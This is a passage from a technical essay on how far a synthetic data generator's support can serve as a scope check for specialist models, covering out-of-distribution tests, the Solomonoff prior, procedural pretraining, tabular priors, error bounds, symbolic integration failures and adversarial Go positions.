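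*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) distorts each image before measuring its likelihood, distorting it more the less it resembles a stored set of in-scope examples. On standard benchmarks, this restores the expected order, with in-scope images scoring higher than out-of-scope ones. The method also works when the model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that the comparison with the stored examples accounts for much of the improvement. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) applies typicality to features from pretrained image networks instead of pixels, and reports better results than earlier unsupervised methods. Both approaches use information from outside the generative model's likelihood, and a developer would have to test them like any other learned detector.

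### When the probabilities are exact

A developer who has the generator's code can sometimes avoid these estimation problems by calculating the true probabilities. Generator B shows why that may not be enough. Suppose B chooses each operator with probability 1/3 and, from the second number on, flips a fair coin after each number to decide whether to stop. Then

- 7−5 has probability (1/20)² × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,400;
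- 12×4 has probability 1 in 48,000;
- 37+58 has probability 1 in 960,000.

If users only need addition, any threshold that accepts 37+58 also accepts the other two. A typicality test doesn't help either, because 37+58 and 37−58 have exactly the same probability, so no test that uses only probability can distinguish them.

For continuous data, densities also depend on the choice of coordinates, as noted earlier. Suppose a generator draws squares with sides uniformly distributed between 1 and 3. The density over side length is 1/2 for every square, but the density over area a is 1/(4√a), which falls from 1/4 for the smallest square to 1/12 for the largest. A density threshold could therefore reject large squares when applied to area but treat all squares equally when applied to side length.

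Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any positive density on a convex space and any continuous score bounded below by a positive constant, there is an invertible recoding under which each point's density equals its score. A recoding can therefore give outliers high densities and ordinary points low ones without changing what the data describe. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

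One of their examples needs no deliberate recoding. They generate an image in which nearly all pixels are close to black, with a few white ones and a few in one particular dark grey. Density and typicality tests both flag only the dark grey pixels, because the white ones fall in such a small range of colours that their density is as high as that of the black pixels. People would probably pick out the white pixels as the anomalies.

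An invertible recoding of strings leaves each string's probability unchanged, so the recoding proofs do not carry over directly to strings. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar choice arises when deciding which inputs count as the same. For generator A, the developer must decide whether 37+58 and 037+58 are one input or two.

They recommend comparing the density with that of an explicit background distribution. The ratio does not depend on the coordinates, since a recoding changes both densities by the same factor. But the developer must specify how out-of-scope inputs are distributed. For B, a background of subtractions would work, but a developer who knows to expect subtractions can simply reject any string with a minus sign.

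### The Solomonoff prior as a scope test

There is one distribution that seems to avoid choosing a particular background. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s as a general starting point for prediction. Imagine a universal computer whose program is a sequence of random bits, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. The probability that it prints x and stops is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that prints x,

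where |p| is the program's length in bits. This is the idealised form of generator C, and many people call it the Solomonoff prior.

By the coding theorem, which *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) restates, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. A check that accepts x when m(x) is at least 2^(−k) therefore accepts the compressible strings, those that a program of about k bits can print.

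Such a check can exclude many random strings. The values of m add up to at most 1, so at most 2ᵏ strings can pass. But the developer has to set k high enough to accept what users need, and the check then accepts the neighbouring tasks too. There are 2¹⁶⁰ strings of 40 symbols, and the table gives the number that belong to each task.

| Task, with 40 symbols | Example of the form | Number of strings |
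|---|---|---|
| Sum of two numbers (needed) | 37+58 | 2^134.8 |
| Subtraction | 7−5 | 2^134.8 |
| Multiplication | 12×4 | 2^134.8 |
| Three-term sum | 2+3+4 | 2^135.6 |
| Number times a bracketed difference | 12×(4−7) | 2^128.8 |

To accept most of the sums, the threshold k must be at least about 135 bits, plus a few bits for describing the form. A program can print any string in another row by storing its position in a list of all strings of that form, so these strings need about as many bits as the sums, or fewer. A threshold with a few bits to spare accepts nearly all of them. It also accepts forty sevens in a row, which a very short program can print. It rejects most 40-symbol strings with many operators, but only because they contain more information.

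The same holds for any other simple source of inputs. *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008) recounts Leonid Levin's theorem that there is a universal distribution, which is at least a constant times each distribution in a very broad class, including all computable ones. For the Solomonoff prior, the constant for a distribution Q can be about 2^(−K(Q)), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program that computes Q. An input that another generator produces fairly often therefore has a fairly high value of m if that generator's code is short. Most structured requests that a developer would want to exclude come from sources with reasonably short descriptions.

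Limiting the running time does not remove this weakness. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) states that for every distribution that an efficient program can sample, some time-limited universal distribution dominates it in much the same way.

Also, no algorithm can compute m exactly, for the reason already given for C. The constants depend on the choice of programming language, and for a short input such as 7−5 they can outweigh everything else.

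A more careful use of the prior is as the background in a ratio. The *randomness deficiency* of x with respect to a generator's distribution P is

d(x) = log₂ (m(x) / P(x)).

A high value means that x has a much simpler description than one would expect of an output from P. The average of m(x)/P(x) over the generator's own outputs is at most 1, so a fresh output has a deficiency of 20 bits or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The test is hard to improve on in general. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that, among all tests whose values a program can approximate from below, one is universal, meaning at least as sensitive as any other up to a constant factor.

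The deficiency test still doesn't identify which task an input belongs to. For generator B, 37+58 and 37−58 have equal probability and nearly equal complexity, so their deficiencies are nearly equal. The test can also reject inputs that the specialist should answer. For generator A, a sum of two thirty-digit numbers whose digits are all sevens has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁹. If a 150-bit program can print this sum, its deficiency is over 100 bits, and the test rejects it as too regular even though it is a valid sum.

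For the universal generator, P(x) = m(x), so the deficiency is zero for every string and no threshold above zero rejects anything. *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* describes a more general version of this result. It calls a distribution *neutral* if every outcome passes the universal randomness test, and notes that such distributions exist. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) says that these distributions "have no non-random reals", where a real is an infinite sequence of bits.

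## What a model gains from a richer generator

A developer who accepts a weaker scope check usually expects a better model in return. Many studies find that broader training data does improve models, but they measure three different gains, which people often confuse:

- **Coverage.** The model handles inputs that the narrower generator never produced. A specialist trained on generator B can learn to answer 12×4, which generator A never writes.
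- **Faster learning.** The model needs fewer examples to learn a task that the narrower generator already covered. For instance, practice with subtraction might help a specialist to learn addition.
- **Transfer.** Training helps the model with a task that neither generator produces. A network trained on arithmetic might learn to sort numbers more quickly.

Only coverage requires the scope check to accept more inputs. If subtraction only helps the specialist learn addition, the developer can train on both and keep A's check. If arithmetic helps a network learn sorting, the developer can continue training it on a generator of sorting problems and build the check from that generator. A developer who wants the network to sort numbers without this extra training is asking for coverage, and so needs a check that accepts sorting problems.

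### Easier tasks that made a hard one learnable

The most striking gain in learning speed comes from the bit-string task of Michaud and colleagues, in which the network predicts whether the selected task bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each of the four control bits selects a separate group of four from the 64 task bits. An "atomic" task has one control bit on, so it uses four task bits, while the "composite" task has all four on and uses sixteen.

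Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on equal shares of the four atomic tasks and the composite task. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 × 10⁹ samples, and those usually needed no more than 2 × 10⁸. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 × 10⁹ samples. A fifth of the mixed data was composite, so a typical successful network needed at most about 40 million composite examples, whereas networks trained only on the composite task failed to learn it from two billion.

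Parity (odd-or-even) problems are hard to learn because a partial solution is no better than guessing. Even the parity of 15 of the 16 relevant bits matches the right answer only half the time. There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the mixture compute the four atomic answers in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second, so they never have to find all 16 bits at once.

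Networks with a single hidden layer did worse, as this explanation predicts. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite task from the mixture, and they took much longer. But they still learned it faster than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the atomic tasks must also help in some other way.

An exact check for the composite task accepts one control pattern and rejects fifteen sixteenths of all 68-bit strings. The check for the mixed generator rejects only eleven sixteenths. A developer who wants only the composite task can use the stricter check, since the atomic tasks are needed only during training.

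Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong such effects are in practice. They note that narrow training works in many domains. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Most practical tasks also reward a partly correct method, but their task does not.

### Warming up on abstract data

Language models can also learn faster if they first train briefly on non-linguistic data. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on sequences from simple algorithms, such as lists with their duplicates removed, and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. After 2.1 million tokens of abstract data, a model needed 45 per cent less web text, or about 295 million fewer tokens, to predict as well as one without this warm-up. The reduction was 33 per cent for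 code, and 14 per cent for mathematics with a somewhat longer warm-up. The benefit persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

The structure of the abstract data mattered, because shuffling the symbols in each sequence before training small networks removed the benefit of the warm-up. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so the warm-up does more than set the weights to a convenient size.

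Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a more varied generator. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state together, each according to the states of its neighbours. The generator works as follows:

1. Draw a small neural network with random weights to serve as the rule for changing states.
2. Fill a 12 × 12 grid with random states, ten of which are possible.
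3. Apply the rule repeatedly and record the grids.
4. Discard the sequence if a standard compression program shrinks it to half its size or less.

Every sequence has a new rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from earlier grids. Models trained this way had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current pattern as untrained models. Such heads also help models predict text.

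Warming up a 3-billion-parameter model on 164 million automaton tokens before training it on educational web pages lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 6 per cent. The model also reached the final perplexity of a model without the warm-up 1.6 times faster. In another comparison, the automaton warm-up did better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. On general web pages, however, the improvement shrank from 8.6 per cent at 400 million parameters to 5.8 per cent at 3 billion.

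Gains on reasoning tests varied. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts per task, it rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. One of the coding tests showed no statistically significant gain.

Most of these experiments compare training on some abstract data with training on none, so they don't show that a richer generator beats a narrower one. For example, a parser can check balanced brackets exactly in time proportional to their length, yet training on them raised small networks' accuracy at retrieving an item from a long list from 10 to 98 per cent.

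Two comparisons are more relevant to expressiveness. Lee and colleagues found that training on data from automata before language helped more than training on balanced brackets, although the two kinds of data differ in many other ways. Jiang and colleagues mixed sequences from two tasks, removing duplicates from a list and merging two lists, while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Many of the mixtures worked better than either kind alone, so some of the benefit comes from variety.

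None of this weakens a scope check. The finished models process text, code or mathematics, and their scope depends on those inputs. A check built from the warm-up generator would be useless because it would reject nearly everything their users write.

### Training on random programs

The most expressive generators sample from all programs. Their appeal has a precise mathematical basis. Suppose a generator draws a program c with probability p(c), and that program then produces a string x with probability p_c(x). The overall probability of x is

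m(x) = Σ p(c) p_c(x), summed over all programs c.

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every program c,

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p_c(x) + log₂(1/p(c)).

The left side is the number of bits a perfect predictor for the whole mixture needs to encode x. This is at most log₂(1/p(c)) bits more than a predictor that knows the true program needs, however long x is. With 500 equally likely programs, the difference is at most about 9 bits. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would therefore predict each program's output almost as well as a model built for that program.

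A mixture of all programs predicts every computable source well because it leaves none out, which is also why its scope check is vacuous.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on a practical version of such a mixture. They drew random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. The alphabet had 17 symbols, so a program needs at most 17 steps to output any given symbol, 16 to change a value in memory and one to print it. For every string of up to 58 symbols, there is therefore a program whose output begins with that string, and a membership check would accept every string that short.

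The networks learned to predict the next symbol from 64 million training sequences, but never saw the programs that generated them. Larger networks did better, and all of them beat a benchmark calculated from those programs, although the benchmark is loose.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks, without further training, on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, showed the most transfer, but they were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. One likely reason is that random programs rarely do anything people want. As Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, a program could print the books of Shakespeare, but the generator is extremely unlikely to produce it.

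They also prove that a developer can change the probabilities of the programs without losing universality, under mild conditions that include giving every program a nonzero probability. In their programming language, a better choice of probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. A generator can therefore become much more useful without any change in its support.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) generates data by passing random characters through neural networks with random weights. A model can learn nothing from the random characters themselves, but the networks turn them into partly predictable text. For example, a character that is common at the start of an output is often common at the end too.

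Models trained on this text predicted six simple, unseen datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. In some cases they beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it, but in others they failed to, even though a better way to predict the data was known to exist. When trained further on real data, they learned faster and generalised better than models trained from scratch. These results show that universal generators can teach something that transfers, but they fall far short of the theoretical performance of a perfect predictor.

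### More programs for images

The clearest measurement of how the number of programs affects performance comes from image recognition. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected about 21,000 short programs that draw moving patterns of shapes and textures. They trained a network on 100,000 images generated by these programs, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's features to sort photographs into 100 classes.

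The number of images stayed fixed, so using more programs meant fewer images from each. With 1,089 randomly chosen programs, at about 92 images each, the classifier was right on 42.3 per cent of photographs. Accuracy rose to 47.7 per cent with all 21,000 programs, even though each supplied only about five images. An untrained network scored 17.1 per cent, and a network trained on real photographs of places scored 52.2 per cent.

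Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs. These two results imply a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each doubling. If every program can produce at most N images, a doubling also weakens an exact check by at most one bit. Photographs are outside the generator's support, however, so the accuracy gain comes entirely from transfer, and an exact check would be useless because it would reject every photograph.

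The choice of programs mattered too. A set of 1,089 programs from a source with more expert authors gave 43.3 per cent, one percentage point more than the random selection of the same size.

In a second experiment, Baradad and colleagues trained a larger network on 1.3 million images and tested it on 1,000 classes of photograph. Accuracy was 16.7 per cent with the expert set of 1,089 programs, compared with 23.9 per cent with a collection of fractals. The researchers suspect that the network learned to distinguish programs by obvious features such as background colour and ignored most of what the programs drew. When they blended images from different programs, accuracy rose to 38.4 per cent with the expert set and 44.8 per cent with all 21,000 programs. Having many programs was therefore not enough by itself, since the results also depended on the training method.

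### Richer generators for tables

Models for tables offer the best evidence on coverage, because developers use them directly on real data. The best known, TabPFN, takes a table of labelled rows, such as patients with a known diagnosis, along with some unlabelled rows. It predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. Researchers call the generator of such tables a *prior*, because it determines which patterns the model expects. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) states that such a model works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

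Each of these generators creates a set of rules for how some columns depend on others, then uses them to fill in a table. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) compared several generators by training the same small model on 40,000 tables from each. It reports the average AUROC over two collections of real tables.

| Generator | TabArena (21 tables) | OpenML-CC18 (31 tables) |
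|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL (a later model), version 1 | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL, version 2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Five kinds of rule, one kind per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| The same, with realistic flaws such as missing values | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Tables with one kind of rule and tables with several | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| The same, with realistic flaws | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| All of these, plus shifts between labelled and unlabelled rows, with easier tables first | 0.819 | 0.825 |

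More varied rules helped a lot, and so did realistic flaws when each table used only one kind of rule. But adding the flaws to the more varied rules lowered both scores, and the full combination did not beat the best simpler versions. Bouadi and colleagues, who work for the company that designed the richer generators, attribute this to the fixed budget of 40,000 tables. They expect the combination of varied rules and realistic flaws to score best with more training, but they did not test that.

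The differences were much smaller in a comparison with more training. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of small model on 250,000 tables from each of eleven sources and tested it on 16 real tables. A generator based on the original TabPFN scored 0.852, and the best generator scored 0.866. A TabICL generator that builds its rules from both neural networks and decision trees scored 0.865, compared with 0.864 for a version with only neural networks and 0.836 for one with only trees. The mixture had a better average rank across the 16 tables, but adding trees barely raised the average score.

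The two comparisons used different test tables and different sizes of synthetic table, so their scores are not directly comparable. Bouadi and colleagues also trained for 10,000 steps, while Türkmen and colleagues trained for 250,000. In the shorter experiment, the richer generators may have done better partly because models learned faster from them, and that part of the advantage would shrink with more training.

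Türkmen and colleagues also made training tasks from real tables. A model trained to predict the column that each table's creators had chosen as the target scored 0.781, while one trained to predict randomly chosen columns scored 0.844. The tables were the same, so the greater variety of tasks probably explains the difference.

A richer generator may not weaken a scope check, because the check may already reject nothing. The original TabPFN generator adds normally distributed noise at every layer of its calculations. If that noise reaches every number in the finished table, the support already contains every table of numbers of the given size, and an exact check rejects none of them. A richer generator can make realistic tables more probable, but it can't add any tables of that size to the support. A developer who truncated the noise to get a useful check would then have to weaken that check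 for each new kind of table added to the generator.

### When breadth brings nothing or does harm

Extra variety leaves less training data for each kind of expression. With the probabilities given earlier, only a sixth of generator B's output is sums of two numbers, so a specialist trained on B gets a sixth as many of these sums as one trained on the same amount of data from A. Unless the other expressions help with addition, the specialist trained on B will learn addition more slowly. In the bit-string task, composite examples were only a fifth of the data, but the other four fifths helped enough to compensate.

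Variety can also move the training data away from what users need. When Türkmen and colleagues increased the number of columns in their synthetic tables without adding rows, performance on real tables usually fell. The best of their four settings, with 10 columns and 500 rows, was the closest to the proportions of the real tables.

Sometimes the extra training makes the model worse at a later task. Jiang and colleagues trained small networks on one kind of abstract data, then on four tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

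| Warm-up | Retrieving an item | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Parts of both networks | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

A warm-up on removing duplicates helped with sorting but cut accuracy on reversed addition by more than 30 percentage points. A warm-up on the automaton hurt sorting and helped with reversed addition. In the last row, Jiang and colleagues combined the attention layers of the first network with the remaining layers of the second, and the result beat the network without a warm-up on all four tasks. The harm therefore came partly from carrying over layers that had adapted too closely to the abstract data.

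Jiang and colleagues found that a few million tokens of abstract data were enough and that adding more sometimes brought no benefit.

The most direct evidence against maximum expressiveness comes from the automata. Lee and colleagues varied how many states each cell could have. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, including itself. With two states, those cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible deterministic rules. With ten states, there are 10 to the power of a billion, although a small random network can represent only some of them.

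Lee and colleagues got better long-term results from two-state automata than from automata with 10 or 15 states. The benefit of the two-state automata kept growing with more automaton data, while the benefit of the others peaked at an intermediate amount and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the smaller set of rules concentrates the training data on behaviour that transfers more reliably, and that a larger set would need better guidance about which rules to sample.

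The best level of complexity also depended on what the model had to learn next. Lee and colleagues sorted automaton sequences by how far a compression program could shrink them. Models that later learned from web text did best when first trained on sequences that shrank to no less than 50 per cent of their original size. Models that later learned from code did best with simpler sequences, which shrank to between 30 and 40 per cent. The code itself shrank to 32 per cent, and the web text to between 60 and 70 per cent.

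## What membership says about the model's answers

Specialists can fail badly on inputs inside the generator's support, so acceptance by a scope check does not guarantee a correct answer. They can also succeed on inputs that the generator could never have produced.

### Errors concentrated in a small group

Suppose a specialist gives wrong answers to a share e of its generator's output. Take any group of inputs that makes up a share m of that output, and let e₁ be the error rate on the group and e₂ the error rate on everything else. Then

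e = m e₁ + (1 − m) e₂ ≥ m e₁.

An error rate can't exceed 1, so

e₁ ≤ min(1, e/m).

Nothing in the average rules out the worst case, because all of the errors can fall inside one group.

Generator A writes a number of six or more digits with probability (1/2)⁵, because five coin flips in a row must come out as "add another digit". Both numbers are that long in (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, of its sums. For a specialist that is 99 per cent accurate on A's output, e/m is about 10, so the bound is 1. The specialist could therefore get all of these long sums wrong, even though A's check would accept them. If it did, and half of the users' requests were long sums, about half of its answers would be wrong.

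A developer who suspects such a problem can use the generator's code to draw test inputs only from the group in question, though this only works for groups that somebody has thought of. If the specialist answers 3,000 long sums correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate for that group is about 0.1 per cent. It would take about three million ordinary samples from A to get 3,000 long sums.

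Richer generators tend to make the bound weaker. A generator's probabilities add up to one, so any new kind of output takes probability away from the old kinds. Only a sixth of B's output is sums of two numbers, which cuts the share of long sums to about 0.016 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy on long sums, the bound allows one error in about 20,000 of A's inputs, but only one in about 120,000 of B's. If a generator samples programs and draws program c with probability p(c), the error rate on that program's output can be as high as e/p(c), where e is the average error rate. If p(c) is one in a million, the bound is informative only when e is below one in a million.

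The bound describes the worst case, and models often do much better. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) trained networks to calculate the eigenvalues of random matrices. Networks trained on matrices with independent random entries failed completely on matrices with only positive eigenvalues, which are rare in that training distribution. Networks trained on matrices whose eigenvalues followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, reached 95 per cent accuracy on every test set. A follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), reports 100 per cent accuracy on matrices with only positive eigenvalues, although these made up 0.4 per cent of the training distribution for 8 × 8 matrices and 0.1 per cent for 10 × 10. Accuracy on a rare group therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training data, as well as on the group's share of it.

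### Labelled examples of hard problems

For some tasks, no fast generator can supply every input together with its correct answer. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove this for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof uses the seed as a short certificate.

Suppose a specialist has to say whether a logical formula is satisfiable, and a generator writes formulas with correct "yes" or "no" labels in polynomial time. The argument then runs as follows:

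1. If the generator can write a formula with the label "yes", the seed is a short proof that the label is right.
2. The seed proves a "no" label in the same way.
3. The task of labelling the generator's own formulas is therefore in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.
4. If this restricted task were still NP-hard, someone could translate any unsatisfiable formula into one of the generator's "no" examples and use that example's seed as a short proof. NP and coNP would then be equal.

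Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, the generator must miss some formulas, and the ones it produces form an easier problem than the original. The earlier generator of satisfiable formulas can produce every formula labeled "yes", so a developer who extends it with "no" examples will always miss some unsatisfiable formulas. A parser used as a scope check would accept the missing formulas too.

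Yehuda and colleagues also construct an extreme case. They take an NP-hard set of strings that any polynomial-time process almost never produces, and add a bit to the front of each string. They choose the bit so that it equals the correct label on nearly every string an efficient generator produces. A specialist could then score almost perfectly by reading that one bit, without learning anything about the underlying problem. They conjecture that many NP-hard problems have a milder version of this fault.

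#### The query-containment experiment

In the experiment, the model gets two database queries and must decide whether every result of the first would also be a result of the second, whatever the database contains. For example, "customers in Paris who bought shoes" is contained in "customers in Paris". The problem is NP-complete even in the experiment's simplified form, where each query is a list of conditions joined by "and".

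Yehuda and colleagues labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 new pairs from each one by applying rewrites that preserve the answer, because labelling millions of pairs with an exact solver would have taken too long. For example, if the first query is contained in the second, replacing two of the first query's variables with one only narrows that query, so the answer is still "yes".

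They trained five recurrent networks on 15 million pairs each. On 500,000 new pairs from the same procedure, the networks averaged 94.2 per cent accuracy. Two other test sets, both labelled by an exact solver, gave lower results:

- **All small pairs.** This set contains all 537,477,120 pairs with two conditions in each query. Accuracy fell even though a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 90 per cent.
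- **Large balanced pairs.** This set contains 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other, about half of them "yes". Accuracy was lower still.

A scope check based on the number of conditions would have accepted both sets. Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the generation method. They report that transformers did no better.

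The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the theorem concerns all possible inputs of growing size and the experiment used small ones. Part of the drop on the small pairs may also come from the balance of answers, since the training data had equal numbers of each answer.

Yehuda and colleagues claim that developers can't efficiently produce a complete labelled training set for an NP-hard problem, not that networks can't learn one. The easier problem that an efficiently generated set does cover is not always trivial, and it may be all that an application needs. For example, matching distorted images is NP-complete in general, yet machine learning does well at vision. The theorem covers only efficient generators that supply labels, so it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning without labels or to data labelled by a slow exact solver.

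### Two ways to generate integrals

Generators for the same task can also teach very different skills. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers to find the integral of a function, written as a formula. They used three generators:

- **Forward:** write a random function and ask SymPy, a conventional algebra program, to integrate it. Discard the function if SymPy fails.
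- **Backward:** write a random function and differentiate it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function the answer.
- **By parts:** combine known integrals into new ones with the rule for integration by parts.

The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of a model's 50 best candidates was correct.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
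|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers average 50, while backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers average 21. A model trained only on backward data learns that integration makes expressions shorter, and it fails on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x), whose integral is long.

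Apart from some simplification, a function is in the backward generator's support if it is the derivative of an expression with at most 15 operators. To decide that exactly, a scope check would have to find the integral, which is the specialist's task. A developer would probably settle for a parser, which accepts the problems from all three generators.

#### Davis's criticism

Lample and Charton reported that their model outperformed Mathematica, a leading commercial algebra program, by 98.4 to 84.0 per cent with a single candidate answer. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, calls the result impressive but the claim "very much overstated". The comparison used only backward problems, which are long expressions that happen to have much shorter integrals. Many other kinds were missing. One of his examples is

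sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)),

which looks frightening but equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward and by-parts generators can't write such a problem, and the forward generator almost never would.

Davis also points out that the model always returns an answer. A small change to a backward problem almost certainly produces a function with no elementary integral, so the model's answer will be wrong. Mathematica would stop without an answer or time out. A parser cannot distinguish the altered problem from the original.

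#### Failures on simple inputs

Davis argued mostly from the design of the data. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the model trained on all three generators and found that it failed on some very simple inputs. It correctly integrated 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴². On functions with coefficients from 1 to 100, a range the training data covers, its first answer was wrong for 45.5 per cent of those of the form kx⁴² and 28.2 per cent of those of the form k₁cos(k₂x). It made no errors on k₁ln(k₂x), where it only needs to copy the coefficients into a template.

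The model also struggled to combine problems that it could solve separately. Welleck and colleagues took powers of x that the model integrated correctly and added them in pairs, as in x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. Its first answer was wrong for 84.9 per cent of the sums.

Their test of large coefficients comes close to the worst case of the bound. In a sample of the training data, 99.4 per cent of positive integers lay between 1 and 100, and only 0.096 per cent between 1,000 and 2,000. The failure rate on some simple functions approached 100 per cent as the coefficients grew. These errors hardly affect accuracy on the generators' own test sets, because large integers are rare there.

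The model's confidence was little help in detecting its errors. On simple functions for which none of its top 500 candidates was right, it still gave its first answer an average probability of about 0.94.

For integration, a developer can check the answer as well as the input by differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original function. Whether two expressions are equal is undecidable in general, as Davis notes, but it is often straightforward to check in practice. An answer that passes is correct no matter how rare the input was, so the system can refuse to answer in most cases where it would otherwise have been wrong. The check can't make the model more capable, however, and even with 50 candidates to choose from, the model still failed on 70.8 per cent of the paired powers.

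#### Later generators

Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) also report, in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, that up to 74 per cent of the expressions in the original tests differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. These near copies don't make the test trivial, since a changed constant can be enough to make the model fail, but they make it a poor guide to the model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of expression. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) warns that even a large number of examples from these generators may cover only a small part of the possible problems.

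Researchers have since built generators that start from established integration methods. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes one that writes an expression with unknown coefficients, then follows the steps of a standard algorithm to find which coefficients make it integrable. Newer generators also produce problems about as long as their answers, which Davis had noticed were missing. Shafiq and colleagues say that the field still has no agreed benchmark. They also say that a model trained on data from both old and new generators to choose between integration methods still had trouble with an independent test set.

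The gap between generators is sometimes narrower. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) trained models to find functions that prove a physical or mathematical system stable. Models trained on backward data, in which the proof was generated before the system, solved 73 to 75 per cent of one set of forward problems. Adding a few forward examples to the training data improved this transfer.

### Legal positions that defeat Go programs

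A rare group of inputs matters more when someone is looking for it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won by steering games towards positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudged. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a skilled player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

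Every move in these games was legal, so a scope check based on the rules of Go would have accepted every position. KataGo's average strength did not protect it either, because random test inputs land in a weak region with probability m, but an opponent who knows where the region is can reach it every time.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding training data. From December 2022 they started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from hand-written positions of this kind, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. In terms of the bound, this increased m for the weak region. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), newly trained opponents still beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One opponent won 91 per cent of its games against the 2023 network with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly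 gives away two stones. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, but it didn't depend on ring-shaped groups, so there was no reason to expect practice against those groups to stop it. A human expert could carry out the new attacks too.

### Competence outside the support

Models can also be right about inputs that the generator never writes. Lample and Charton's forward generator discards every function that SymPy can't integrate, so those functions lie outside its support. The model trained on its output nevertheless integrated some of them, including

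x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1,

whose integral is x² tan(x) + x. Lample and Charton give examples of this but no success rate.

Welleck and colleagues measured how quickly this ability declines as problems get longer. The model had been trained on random expressions with at most 15 operators. Its first answer was right for 89.3 per cent of problems built with 20 operators, 62.9 per cent with 30 and 40.8 per cent with 35. It was therefore wrong more often on kx⁴², with familiar coefficients, than on problems built with 30 operators, twice the training maximum.

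#### How many tasks a model needs to see

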